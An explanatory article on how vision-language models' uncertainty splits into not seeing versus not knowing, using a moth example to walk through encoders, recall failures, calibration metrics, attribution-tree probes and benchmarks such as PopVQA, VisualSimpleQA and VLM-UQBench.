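# How vision-language models report what they cannot see and what they do not know

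## Two reasons a vision-language model may not know an answer

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read labels, interpret charts and identify plants, buildings and animals, and many of their questions ask for more than the image shows. A model can fail to answer such questions for two reasons. The first is perceptual uncertainty, which is doubt about what the image shows because it is degraded, blocked, ambiguous or not detailed enough. The second is knowledge uncertainty, which is doubt about a fact that the image does not show, such as the name or history of the thing in it.

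A model shown a photograph of a moth and asked "Where is this insect native to?" may get the answer wrong because it can't identify the moth or because it doesn't know where that species lives. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked a model nearly the same question about a picture of a pale tussock, a greyish moth of Europe and Asia. The model answered that it was native to the East Coast of North America. When they then asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, the model said yes, so it could match the photograph to the right name even though it had given the wrong location.

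Small changes to the photograph, or to what the model has learned, change what an accurate report of the uncertainty would contain.

| The case | What is lacking | An accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| The moth is in the picture but blurred | Wing detail | The picture shows a pale moth, but blur hides the markings that would identify it. A sharper photograph would help. |
| The moth is out of frame | The moth | The picture shows a twig and no insect. Only another photograph, or the insect's name, would help. |
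| The photograph is sharp and the species unfamiliar | The name | The wings are plainly visible, greyish white with dark wavy lines, but the model cannot name the species. |
| The model recognises the species but does not know its range | The range | This is a pale tussock. The model does not know where it is native; a reference work would settle it. |

The blurred photograph is a case of degraded evidence, because the needed detail is in the image but is obscured by blur, darkness, compression or an obstacle. An accurate report need not be a flat refusal, since a blurred picture may support "a moth" without supporting any particular species. The empty twig is a case of missing evidence, where the image may be sharp but doesn't contain what the question asks about. Confusing the two cases can send someone with a good photograph back out to take another, or lead someone with a useless one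 to search a field guide.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. An image has to reach the model in the same form. The tutorial *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual design. A visual encoder cuts the picture into square patches of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It then runs the patches through a transformer, a network whose layers let each patch take in information from the others. The output is a sequence of visual tokens.

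The sequence is often short. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the encoder turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to leave 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a moth that takes up a quarter of the picture's width is four tokens wide. A linear projection then converts the tokens to the size the language model uses, and they enter the prompt alongside the words of the question.

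The image encoder can lose fine detail. In *ResVision*, the AllSpark Team (2026) examined the encoder of Qwen3.8, in which one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. They fitted simple decoders to reconstruct striped patterns from the tokens, and the reconstruction dropped below their threshold once the stripes repeated more often than about every 42 pixels. In one of their photographs, a person can see four white stripes on a shoe, but the shoe is 63 pixels wide and spans only two tokens, and the model counted three stripes. When the team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model counted four. Enlarging a photograph adds no information and only changes how the encoder samples it.

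Perceptual uncertainty thus depends partly on the model. A person may be able to make out a small moth in a sharp picture of a garden when the model can't. To report this accurately, the model would ask for a close crop of the same picture instead of a new one. Information that survives encoding may also fail to reach the answer. In another test, the AllSpark Team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A linear classifier identified the number of shapes from the visual tokens without error. The language model, given the same tokens, was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens and never when there were more. When the model miscounts in this test, its input still contains the information needed to count correctly, so it would be false to report that the picture was unclear.

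### Recognition and recall

To get from the visual tokens to the moth's native range, the model has to recognize the moth. Recognition means linking what is seen to a known thing, such as a particular species, building or person. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a two-step process in which the model identifies the thing in the image, then connects it to what it has stored. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) calls this a two-hop problem and looks for the network layers where each hop takes place.

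When a question contains the words "pale tussock", the early layers of a language model retrieve facts associated with those words, and later layers carry the relevant fact to the point where the answer begins. When the question relies on a photograph instead, the model has to identify the object from the image. To find out at which layers the object's identity becomes available, Venhoff and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's hidden states, at every layer of five models. Three were LLaVA models, in which a small adapter connects a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model. In these, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply only in the middle and late layers, after the layers that retrieve facts. The probes did well throughout in Gemma-3-12B, which Google trained on images and text together from the start, and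 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an adapter model with a very large amount of image training.

The delay measurably lowers accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues asked 14 models about things shown in pictures and about the same things named in text, counting only pictures that the model had identified correctly. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 30% correct with text to 19% with pictures, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% with both. Copying the early-layer outputs of the text model into the three LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions. This is good evidence that the early layers matter, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

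A recall failure is a case of this kind. The model recognises the thing, and it can state the fact when the question names the thing but not when the question only shows it. Vo and colleagues count this as a separate outcome, one of five in their tests. It complicates the fourth row of the moth table, because "the model does not know the range" would be true when the model sees the photograph and false when the same model reads the moth's name. Asking the model to reason in writing before it answers often helps, presumably because the name is then in the text. With that instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 28% to 43% in tests by Venhoff and colleagues, although LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve.

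Newer models reason at length by default, and most of their errors come at the earlier step of identifying what the picture shows. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 1,257 questions that refer to a person, place or thing only through a picture. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the thing for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, so they mostly had the facts they needed.

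It is harder to tell whether a model fails to recognise something because it cannot see it or because it lacks the knowledge to identify it. Supplying the name helps a model that could not make out the wings as much as one that saw them perfectly but had never learned to associate them with a species, so the 84.9% does not separate the two. A second experiment by Min and colleagues comes closer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in some of eight attempts and wrongly in others, which means the model had learned the necessary association. Into the reasoning behind a wrong answer they inserted either a telling visible detail or a further general description of the image. Compared with inserting nothing, the telling detail raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the general description raised it by 2.1. In one painting the detail was a pair of keys, the traditional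 attribute of Saint Peter. The keys were in plain view and the model had learned the association, but when its reasoning did not mention the keys, it mistook the two apostles for doctors.

Recognition draws on both the picture and stored knowledge, and more of one makes up for less of the other. An entomologist can name a moth from a poor photograph because a small part of the wing pattern is enough. But even an expert may be unable to identify a species from a flawless photograph. The New Zealand moth *Tingena enodis*, for example, can be reliably distinguished from its close relatives only by the shape of the male genitalia, which a picture of a resting moth does not show.

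When a model cannot name a moth in a photograph, a workable rule is to ask whether an expert could identify it from the same picture. If not, the doubt is perceptual, even if the image is sharp. If so, the doubt concerns knowledge. A researcher who has an expert's label can apply this rule more easily than the model can, because a model that has never learned a species cannot tell which markings would identify it or whether the photograph shows them. The most it can accurately report may be that the image is sharp and the species is unfamiliar.

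### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Much of the research on vision-language models uses an older pair of terms from statistics, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and remains however much information is added. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the Swahili word in a dictionary and has no similar way to find out how the coin will land.

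Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on what further information is available, so a missing fact cannot simply be classed as epistemic and a bad photograph as aleatoric. In the moth example, a field guide supplies the missing range and a second photograph supplies the missing wing, so both doubts are reducible. If the moth has flown off and only the blurred picture remains, the doubt about its markings becomes irreducible, although neither the picture nor the model has changed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the point more generally. Two classes that overlap when a learner has one measurement of each example may separate completely once it has a second, and uncertainty that was aleatoric in the old setting vanishes in the new one. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing about engineering risk in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, include this dependence in their definition, which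 counts an uncertainty as epistemic if the person modelling it sees a possibility of reducing it.

Because the definition depends on the modeller, researchers label the same doubt differently. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) treats ambiguity in an image as "visual epistemic uncertainty", while *FUSE* (2026) counts ambiguity or noise in the input as aleatoric. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, put both missing facts and missing image content in their epistemic class, which merges the two cases that the owner of the moth photograph needs to distinguish. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the two categories alone are insufficient for language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, drop both categories and sort uncertainty by whether it arises in the image, in the question,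 or in the fit between them. This scheme covers the blurred moth well, but it has no category for a moth that the model recognises but whose range it does not know, since the image and the question are both sound.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the standard definitions contradict each other even in toy problems. Suppose a learner has ruled out every hypothesis except two, and those two make opposite predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses left. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate by measurement. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues review, estimates of the two rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They still see a use for the terms in training,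 for instance when a developer is choosing which new examples to collect. In a conversation, where the model can ask a follow-up question, they think the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty becomes a matter of choice.

All that remains of the distinction is the question of what would reduce the uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) make this question precise in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* by defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce. An experiment may be a clarifying question, a search or a better input. They measure the reduction by expected information gain, which is the entropy of the answer before the experiment minus its expected entropy afterwards. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread.

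In the moth example, we assume that four regions are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits, and that each experiment either settles the question or changes nothing. If the moth is blurred or out of frame, a good photograph gives 2 bits of information, provided that the model would recognise the species. If the photograph is sharp but the species is unfamiliar, a new photograph gives nothing, while the name gives 2 bits if the model has the range stored under that name. If the model recognises the species but doesn't know its range, neither a new photograph nor the name gives any information, but looking the species up gives 2 bits. Only the photograph separates perceptual from knowledge uncertainty in all four cases. Supplying the name, as Min and colleagues do in their test, helps in three of them.

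The distinction between the two reasons matters only if someone can act on it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide immediately. An app that must label every photograph with a region is in that position, but an app that can ask for another picture or run a search can use the distinction.

### What a model can report

Self-report is what a model says about its own uncertainty, and it takes three forms: a confidence, a refusal, or a reason for either.

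Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes out, as a number ("60%") or in words ("probably Europe"). It differs from internal confidence, which a researcher computes from the model's token probabilities or hidden states. The two can disagree, and a user normally sees only the stated confidence. Abstention is declining to answer because the answer cannot be determined or the model does not know it. Neither stated confidence nor abstention shows why the model is unsure. For example, all four versions of the moth photograph could produce the same 25%, or the same "I can't tell".

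Kirchhof and colleagues argue that a language model should explain in words which answers are still possible, why it cannot choose between them, and what information would help. They grant that a number is better when the recipient is another program, which can apply a cut-off to 0.6 far more easily than to a paragraph. They also warn that a list of possibilities has to reflect the model's actual state and not merely the lists that commonly appear in its training data. The reasons a model gives carry the same risk. "The image quality is too low" is a stock phrase, and a model may use it when it rightly declines to name a moth in a sharp photograph, even though the actual reason is that it never learned the moth's name.

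### Scoring confidence on ten answers

Researchers usually judge a model's confidence by comparing it with whether the answers were right. They commonly use three measures. To see how these differ, suppose a model answers one question about each of ten insect photographs and gets nine right. The table shows three ways it might have assigned its confidence.

| Pattern | Nine right answers | One wrong answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
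|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Separating | 95% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 1 |
| Timid | 30% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.442 | 1 |

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. In the constant pattern, all the answers fall into one group with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, so the ECE is zero. In the separating pattern, nine tenths of the answers have 95% confidence and are all right, which is a gap of 0.05. The one remaining answer has 45% confidence and is wrong, which is a gap of 0.45. The ECE is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09.

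The constant pattern scores better by this measure, though it doesn't help a user find the wrong answer. This is partly because the sample is small. A group with one answer is either 0% or 100% right, so it can never match a confidence of 45%. But a larger sample would not fix the more basic problem, which is that a model that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, whatever that accuracy is. Even a model that is right half the time gets an ECE of zero if it always gives 50% as its confidence, which is why Chandu and colleagues object that ECE doesn't directly measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues add that ECE is less informative for open-ended answers.

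The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't group answers, and lower scores are better. The constant pattern has a squared difference of 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on the wrong one, for an average of 0.09. The separating pattern has 0.0025 on each right answer and 0.2025 on the wrong one, for an average of 0.0225. The Brier score therefore ranks the separating pattern first, while ECE ranks it second. Because the score reflects both calibration and separation, a poor score alone doesn't show which of them is responsible.

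AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers contain nine such pairs. In the constant pattern all nine are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. In the separating pattern the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so AUROC is 1. If one right answer had received only 40%, it would have been 8/9, or 0.89. The timid pattern also scores 1, because AUROC ignores the scale. A user who took its 30% literally would throw away nine right answers, but a program with a cut-off at 20% would sort all ten correctly.

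None of these measures shows why an answer was wrong. With the same confidences, the ECE, Brier score and AUROC would be the same whether the one wrong answer came from a blurred photograph or from a sharp photograph of a moth whose range the model had never learned. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the picture or the question and see whether the answer changes.

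## Tests that show which stage of an answer failed

Vo and colleagues look for the cause of a wrong answer by putting each picture and question through a fixed series of tests, which they call an attribution tree. They check whether the model recognises the thing in the picture, whether it answers the question, and whether it does better when the question names the thing. They also damage the picture step by step to find when recognition fails.

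### The attribution tree

The recognition check consists of four yes-or-no questions. Shown the moth, the model must say yes when asked whether the insect is a pale tussock moth, and no when that name is replaced with each of three other insect names picked at random. Vo and colleagues first asked models to name the thing in the image, but many replies were aliases, partial names or broader categories, which made them hard to grade. A model that guessed at random would pass 1 time in 16, and one that always said yes would never pass.

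If the model passes, the researchers ask it the original question about where the insect is native. If it answers wrongly, they put the insect's name into the question and ask again, with the picture still in view.

To make poor pictures, they took sharp photographs that had passed the check and applied blur, noise, JPEG compression and downsampling together, at four levels of severity. After each level they asked the model again whether the insect was a pale tussock, and they kept the first version for which the model no longer said yes. One photograph can therefore appear in the data twice, once sharp and once damaged.

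| What the model does with the moth | Label |
|---|---|
| Rejects the right name for the sharp picture, or accepts a wrong one | Unknown entity |
| Accepts the right name for the sharp picture but not for a damaged copy | Visual-evidence failure |
| Passes the check and gives the right range | Success |
| Passes the check, gives the wrong range, and corrects it when the question names the moth | Unrecallable fact |
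| Passes the check and gives the wrong range both times | Unknown fact |

The model that placed the moth on the East Coast of North America had accepted the moth's name, so its error belongs in one of the last two rows. Another model failed at an earlier stage. Shown the Mukden Palace in Shenyang, it placed the complex in Beijing, and when asked whether this was the Mukden Palace, it identified it as the Forbidden City. Vo and colleagues label a recall failure "unrecallable fact". Their tree covers degraded evidence but has no label for missing evidence, such as a moth that is out of frame, because every picture shows the subject of the question.

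The recognition check can be too easy. The three wrong names come from the same broad group as the right one, so for a moth they might be other insects, such as a beetle, a grasshopper and a dragonfly. A model that can tell only that the picture shows a moth could reject all three and accept the right name. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass without recognizing the thing precisely enough to answer the question. The check can also be too strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of the four questions right would pass only 66% of the time.

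For reasons like these, they call the labels operational, meaning that each records how the model behaved in these tests but does not establish why. The order of the tests also affects the label. A model that can neither recognise the moth nor say where pale tussocks live is labelled "unknown entity", although telling it the name would not help. A model that gives the wrong range when the question names the moth may still have the fact stored and produce it in response to different wording.

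### Where four models failed

Vo and colleagues applied the tree to Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, all open models that run on a single graphics card. They used questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from PopVQA, and questions about plant and animal species from the iNaturalist part of Encyclopedic VQA. They removed yes-or-no questions and any question that at least one of the models answered correctly when a blank white image replaced the picture. This left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 about species. The table gives the range across the four models and excludes the artificially damaged pictures.

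| Outcome | Species questions | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20.8% at best | 34.9% at best |
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Recall failure | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |

On these figures, most errors come after recognition. In the most common case, the model accepts the moth's name but cannot give its range, even when the question names the moth. Min and colleagues found nearly the reverse in newer models that reason at length, and the choice of models probably explains some of the difference. Vo and colleagues count a model as recognizing the moth if it accepts the name "pale tussock", even though it may name another species when it isn't given the name, so their figures probably understate how often recognition fails.

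Work on cultural concepts also suggests that recognition is the weaker step. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models were far better at describing a concept from its name than at identifying it in an image, and the gap was wider in larger models. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised Gemma 3's description score by about 29 points and its recognition score by 11. Going from 4 to 32 billion raised Qwen3-VL's description score by 21 points and its recognition score by fewer than 2. Models were more likely to recognise concepts they could describe, but the correlation was weak, between 0.16 and 0.37.

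### Recall failures

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues built PopVQA to measure recall failures. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, they asked each model to name the subject of a picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked for each fact twice, once using the name (who Robin Williams's spouse was) and once using the picture (who the spouse of the subject of the image was). Accuracy fell from 45.3% with the name to 27.6% with the picture for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 65.6% to 53.4% for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B, and from 47.6% to 43.3% for Qwen2-VL. When asked for a spouse, parent, sibling or child, the models often gave the name of the person in the picture, as if they had identified the person but not gone on to recall the relative.

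Cohen and colleagues propose that identifying the subject uses up most of the model's layers and leaves too few for finding the fact. To see when identification happens, they ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, on two pictures, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden states of the first picture's tokens with those of the second. The model usually named the second subject if they did this before about layer 20, but reliably named the first if they did it after layer 25. By then, the subject's identity had already passed from the image tokens to the rest of the prompt.

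The same idea had already appeared in work on text-only language models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied questions that need two facts in sequence, such as "Who was the mother of the inventor of the transistor?" Models sometimes identified the inventor only in layers that no longer held the fact about the mother. Copying the hidden state from a late layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that text-only models still have this problem and can fail a two-step question after answering each step correctly on its own.

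A shortage of layers doesn't explain everything, though. If it did, the gap between name and picture would be smaller for subjects that a model identifies early. Cohen and colleagues found no such reduction in two versions of LLaVA-MORE, another adapter model. The gap was 18.2 points for subjects identified early and 15.4 for the rest in one version, and 18.3 and 17.0 in the other. Venhoff and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage by copying late states back into earlier layers of three LLaVA models. This recovered only 13% of the lost accuracy, less than copying a text model's outputs to random positions did.

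Placing the text model's own early-layer outputs at well-chosen positions did help, which suggests that the form of the information matters as well as its timing. The image tokens may hold enough information to identify the moth eventually but not resemble the words "pale tussock" closely enough for the early layers to look up its range. This would also explain why it helps to have the model write the name first. When Venhoff and colleagues told Pixtral-12B to reason before answering, its score on pictures rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% that its underlying language model scored on text with the same instruction.

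Venhoff and colleagues found no gap between accuracy from pictures and accuracy from names in Gemma-3-12B, and a gap of only two points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Vo and colleagues tested the same two models and found recall failures in at least 13% of cases for every model. Part of the difference is that Venhoff and colleagues compare total scores, while Vo and colleagues count the questions a model answers correctly from the name but not from the picture. Suppose a model answers 27 questions out of 100 correctly both ways, another 13 only from the picture and another 13 only from the name. It scores 40% either way, so Venhoff and colleagues would report no gap, while Vo and colleagues would report 13 recall failures. Pictures do sometimes help a model answer a question it would miss from the name alone. Cohen and colleagues mention an athlete whose French team shirt shows which language the athlete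 speaks.

The recognition checks also differ. Venhoff and colleagues required the model to produce the name, while Vo and colleagues only required it to accept the name. A model that would never have produced "pale tussock" unprompted can accept the name when it appears in the question, and the tree then counts a recognition failure as a recall failure. The figure of 13% to 21% is therefore probably too high.

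### Predicting the failure before the answer

A researcher needs the right name and the right answer to apply the tree, but an app that identifies moths has neither. For each decision in the tree, Vo and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the outcome from the model's hidden states after the model has processed the picture and the question but before it writes anything. The two sets of hidden states that worked best were those at the last image token and those at the last eight tokens of the prompt.

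They score the probes by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a probe ranks pictures by how likely they are to be damaged, and someone reads down the list. Precision is the share of pictures read so far that are damaged, and recall is the share of all damaged pictures found so far. PR-AUC averages precision over the levels of recall. If two of four pictures are damaged and the probe ranks them first and third, precision is 1 at the first damaged picture and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83, or 83 on the scale used here. A perfect ranking scores 100. A random ranking of a long list scores the percentage of damaged pictures in it, so the chance level varies from one decision to the next, whereas the chance level for AUROC does not.

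| Decision | Best hidden states | PR-AUC | Reported chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Damaged picture or unknown entity | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Recall failure or unknown fact | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe separates damaged pictures from unknown entities almost perfectly. The best uncertainty score computed from the model's answers reaches only 34.0 on the same decision, which is unsurprising because a blurred moth and an unfamiliar one can produce equally uncertain answers. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the score was not. A classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the answers' token probabilities reached 59.1.

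Two of the chance levels that Vo and colleagues report were most likely swapped, along with the uncertainty scores next to them. The damaged and unknown-entity groups were made equal in size, so chance there should be 50, not 31.4. Recall failures make up at most 36% of the errors after recognition on either dataset, so chance for the last decision should be well under 49.8. The probe on the last image token scores 33.2 on that decision, which would be strangely far below chance if chance were 49.8. If the levels were swapped, the 53.5 should be compared with 31.4, and the hidden states are a better guide to whether the model lacks a fact or fails to recall it than the "weak signal" Vo and colleagues describe. The uncertainty scores stay within three points of chance either way.

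The 97.0 has a more serious problem. Every picture in one group, and none in the other, has gone through blur, noise and compression. Even the mildest level includes clearly visible noise, so a probe could score highly by detecting the noise, even if it picked up nothing about whether the model can still make out the wings. The recognition probe may benefit in the same way. Llama's chance level on that decision is 66.3, so 33.7% of its examples count as unrecognised. No model failed to recognise more than 26.4% of the sharp pictures in either dataset, so some of Llama's unrecognised examples must be damaged pictures.

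Vo and colleagues also trained the probes on PopVQA and tested them on the species questions, where the score for separating damaged pictures from unknown entities fell only to 84.9. This shows that the probes had not simply memorised what celebrities and logos look like, but both datasets used the same kinds of damage, so the probes may have learned to detect the damage itself. A better control would apply the same blur and noise to pictures of unknown entities, and include damaged pictures that the model still recognises. Vo and colleagues note that their pictures also leave out natural problems such as poor light, cropping and unusual viewpoints. A probe that had learned to detect noise would not flag a sharp picture of a moth half hidden behind a leaf.

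Choosing among all five outcomes at once is harder than any single decision. Vo and colleagues combined the four probes and got an average PR-AUC of 49.2 over the five outcomes, compared with 41.2 for a single classifier trained to pick the outcome directly. Random ranking would average 20.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Vo and colleagues then used the probes to decide how to handle each question. They kept the model's answer when the probes predicted success, and otherwise used GPT-5, a larger model from OpenAI, in one of four ways.

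| Predicted failure | What GPT-5 supplies |
|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | A cleaned-up version of the picture |
| Unknown entity | The name of the thing and a sentence or two about it |
| Recall failure | The question rewritten to include the name that the original model gave |
| Unknown fact | One to three facts relevant to the question, based on the name that the original model gave |

The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose from 4.8–12.1% to 39.6–46.6% on the species questions and from 21.9–31.5% to 55.1–64.3% on PopVQA. Individual models gained 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points.

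Much of this gain comes from knowledge that GPT-5 supplies. The largest part came from questions in the unknown-fact group, where GPT-5 in effect looks up the moth's range for the original model. Vo and colleagues report that the other three groups often account for around 40% to 60% of the gain, which leaves roughly half for the supplied facts. But GPT-5 also adds knowledge in two of those groups. For an unknown entity, it supplies its own description of the picture. For a blurred picture, it generates a cleaned-up image, and any wing markings that the blur had erased must come from GPT-5's knowledge of what moths look like. Only the rewritten question adds no outside knowledge, since both the name and the fact come from the original model.

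The experiment compares routed help with no help, so it can't show how much the routing contributes. Supplying GPT-5's facts for every question, or assigning the four remedies at random, would provide a baseline. The case for routing is stronger on cost, because it lets an app avoid paying for a search when a sharper photograph would be enough.

### Asking for the same fact without the picture

A simpler design skips the recognition check and asks for each fact twice, once with a picture and once in words alone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people write 500 such pairs for *VisualSimpleQA*. In one pair, the picture question shows two ornate chairs and asks in which city their art style originated, and the text question asks where the Rococo style originated. The answer to both is Paris. They divide the drop in score from text to picture by the text score and call the result relative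 degradation. GPT-4o scored 77.6% with text and 67.6% with pictures, a relative degradation of 12.9%.

| Model | Correct, text | Correct, picture | Relative degradation | Refused, text | Refused, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 67.6% | 12.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4% | 61.4% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.6% | 38.4% | 21.0% | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 50.0% | 40.8% | 18.4% | 26.0% | 13.8% |
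| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.2% | 24.8% | 42.6% | 0.0% | 14.2% |

Vo and colleagues tested two of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Each fails to answer about half the questions correctly even from text, and its accuracy is another nine or ten points lower with the picture. As in the attribution tree, missing facts account for more of these small models' errors than pictures do. The gap between text and picture is larger on the 129 hardest questions, where GPT-4o fell from 56.6% with text to 37.2% with the picture, a drop of about a third.

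Wang and colleagues treat relative degradation as a measure of the visual part of the model, but recall failures also raise it. A model that recognises the chairs as Rococo but can't connect that style to Paris loses the same point as one that misidentifies the style. The measure is also a net figure, like the comparison by Venhoff and colleagues, so questions that a model answers correctly only with the picture cancel out those it answers correctly only from text.

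Refusals further distort the published measure. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision declined 26.0% of the text questions but only 13.8% of those with pictures, while its wrong answers rose from 24.0% to 45.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 67.6% to 47.3%, a relative drop of 30%, compared with 18.4% under the published measure. The other four models in the table refused more often when they had to rely on a picture.

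## Uncertainty computed from probabilities and repeated answers

The attribution tree and the probes of Vo and colleagues depend on labelled examples. Other researchers compute an internal confidence score without labels, using either the probabilities the model assigns to its words or its answers to the same question asked several times. These scores often help predict whether an answer is right. They are much less useful for finding the cause of a wrong answer, and in the tests by Vo and colleagues they could hardly separate blurred pictures from unfamiliar subjects.

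### Four ways to score an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose a model is shown a photo of a pale tussock moth and answers that the moth is native to "North America", which takes two tokens. For the first token, the model gives "North" 50%, "Europe" 25% and "Asia" 25%. After "North", it gives "America" almost 100%.

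Token entropy is the entropy of these probabilities at one step, where p(v) is the probability of token v:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The first token has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, and the second has an entropy of zero. Researchers usually average over the tokens, which gives 0.75 bits. Averaging halves the score only because "North America" is two tokens long.

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. For "North America", it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a sequence probability of only 0.35. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower values mean more confidence. It is 1.41 for "North America" and 1.11 for the ten-token answer.

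These scores depend on wording as well as meaning. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning first. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, with chance deciding each token according to its probability. A second model judges which answers mean the same thing. In its simplest form, the score is the entropy of the groups, where p(c) is the share of answers in group c:

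SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Suppose a model gives ten answers about the moth: "Europe" four times, "It comes from Europe" twice, "Native to Europe" twice and "North America" twice. The entropy is 1.92 bits if these are counted as four different answers, but 0.72 bits if they are grouped into two meanings with shares of 80% and 20%.

To compute P(True), the researcher shows the model the picture, the question and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" has 20%, P(True) is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This is an internal confidence because the researcher reads it from the token probabilities.

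### Testing the scores on labelled sources of uncertainty

Wang and colleagues built VLM-UQBench, released in February 2026, to test how such scores respond to different sources of uncertainty. They started from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Five annotators had marked why people might give different answers to each question. Wang and colleagues used these marks, and then a review by three experts, to select four subsets of 150 examples.

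| Subset | Marks required | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | At most one annotator blames image quality, and at most two choose any one reason related to the question | None |
| Image | At least four blame image quality, and at most two choose any one reason related to the question | Blur, poor light or an obstacle |
| Text | At least three call the question invalid, or at least three call it subjective, and at most one blames image quality | A vague question or a matter of opinion |
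| Cross-modal | All five choose ambiguity, or all five choose missing evidence | The question fits several objects, or the answer is not in the picture |

The image subset covers degraded evidence. The cross-modal subset mixes missing evidence with ambiguous questions, though the two call for different responses from the user. The label that comes closest to marking a missing fact is "difficult question", which Wang and colleagues use only to exclude questions.

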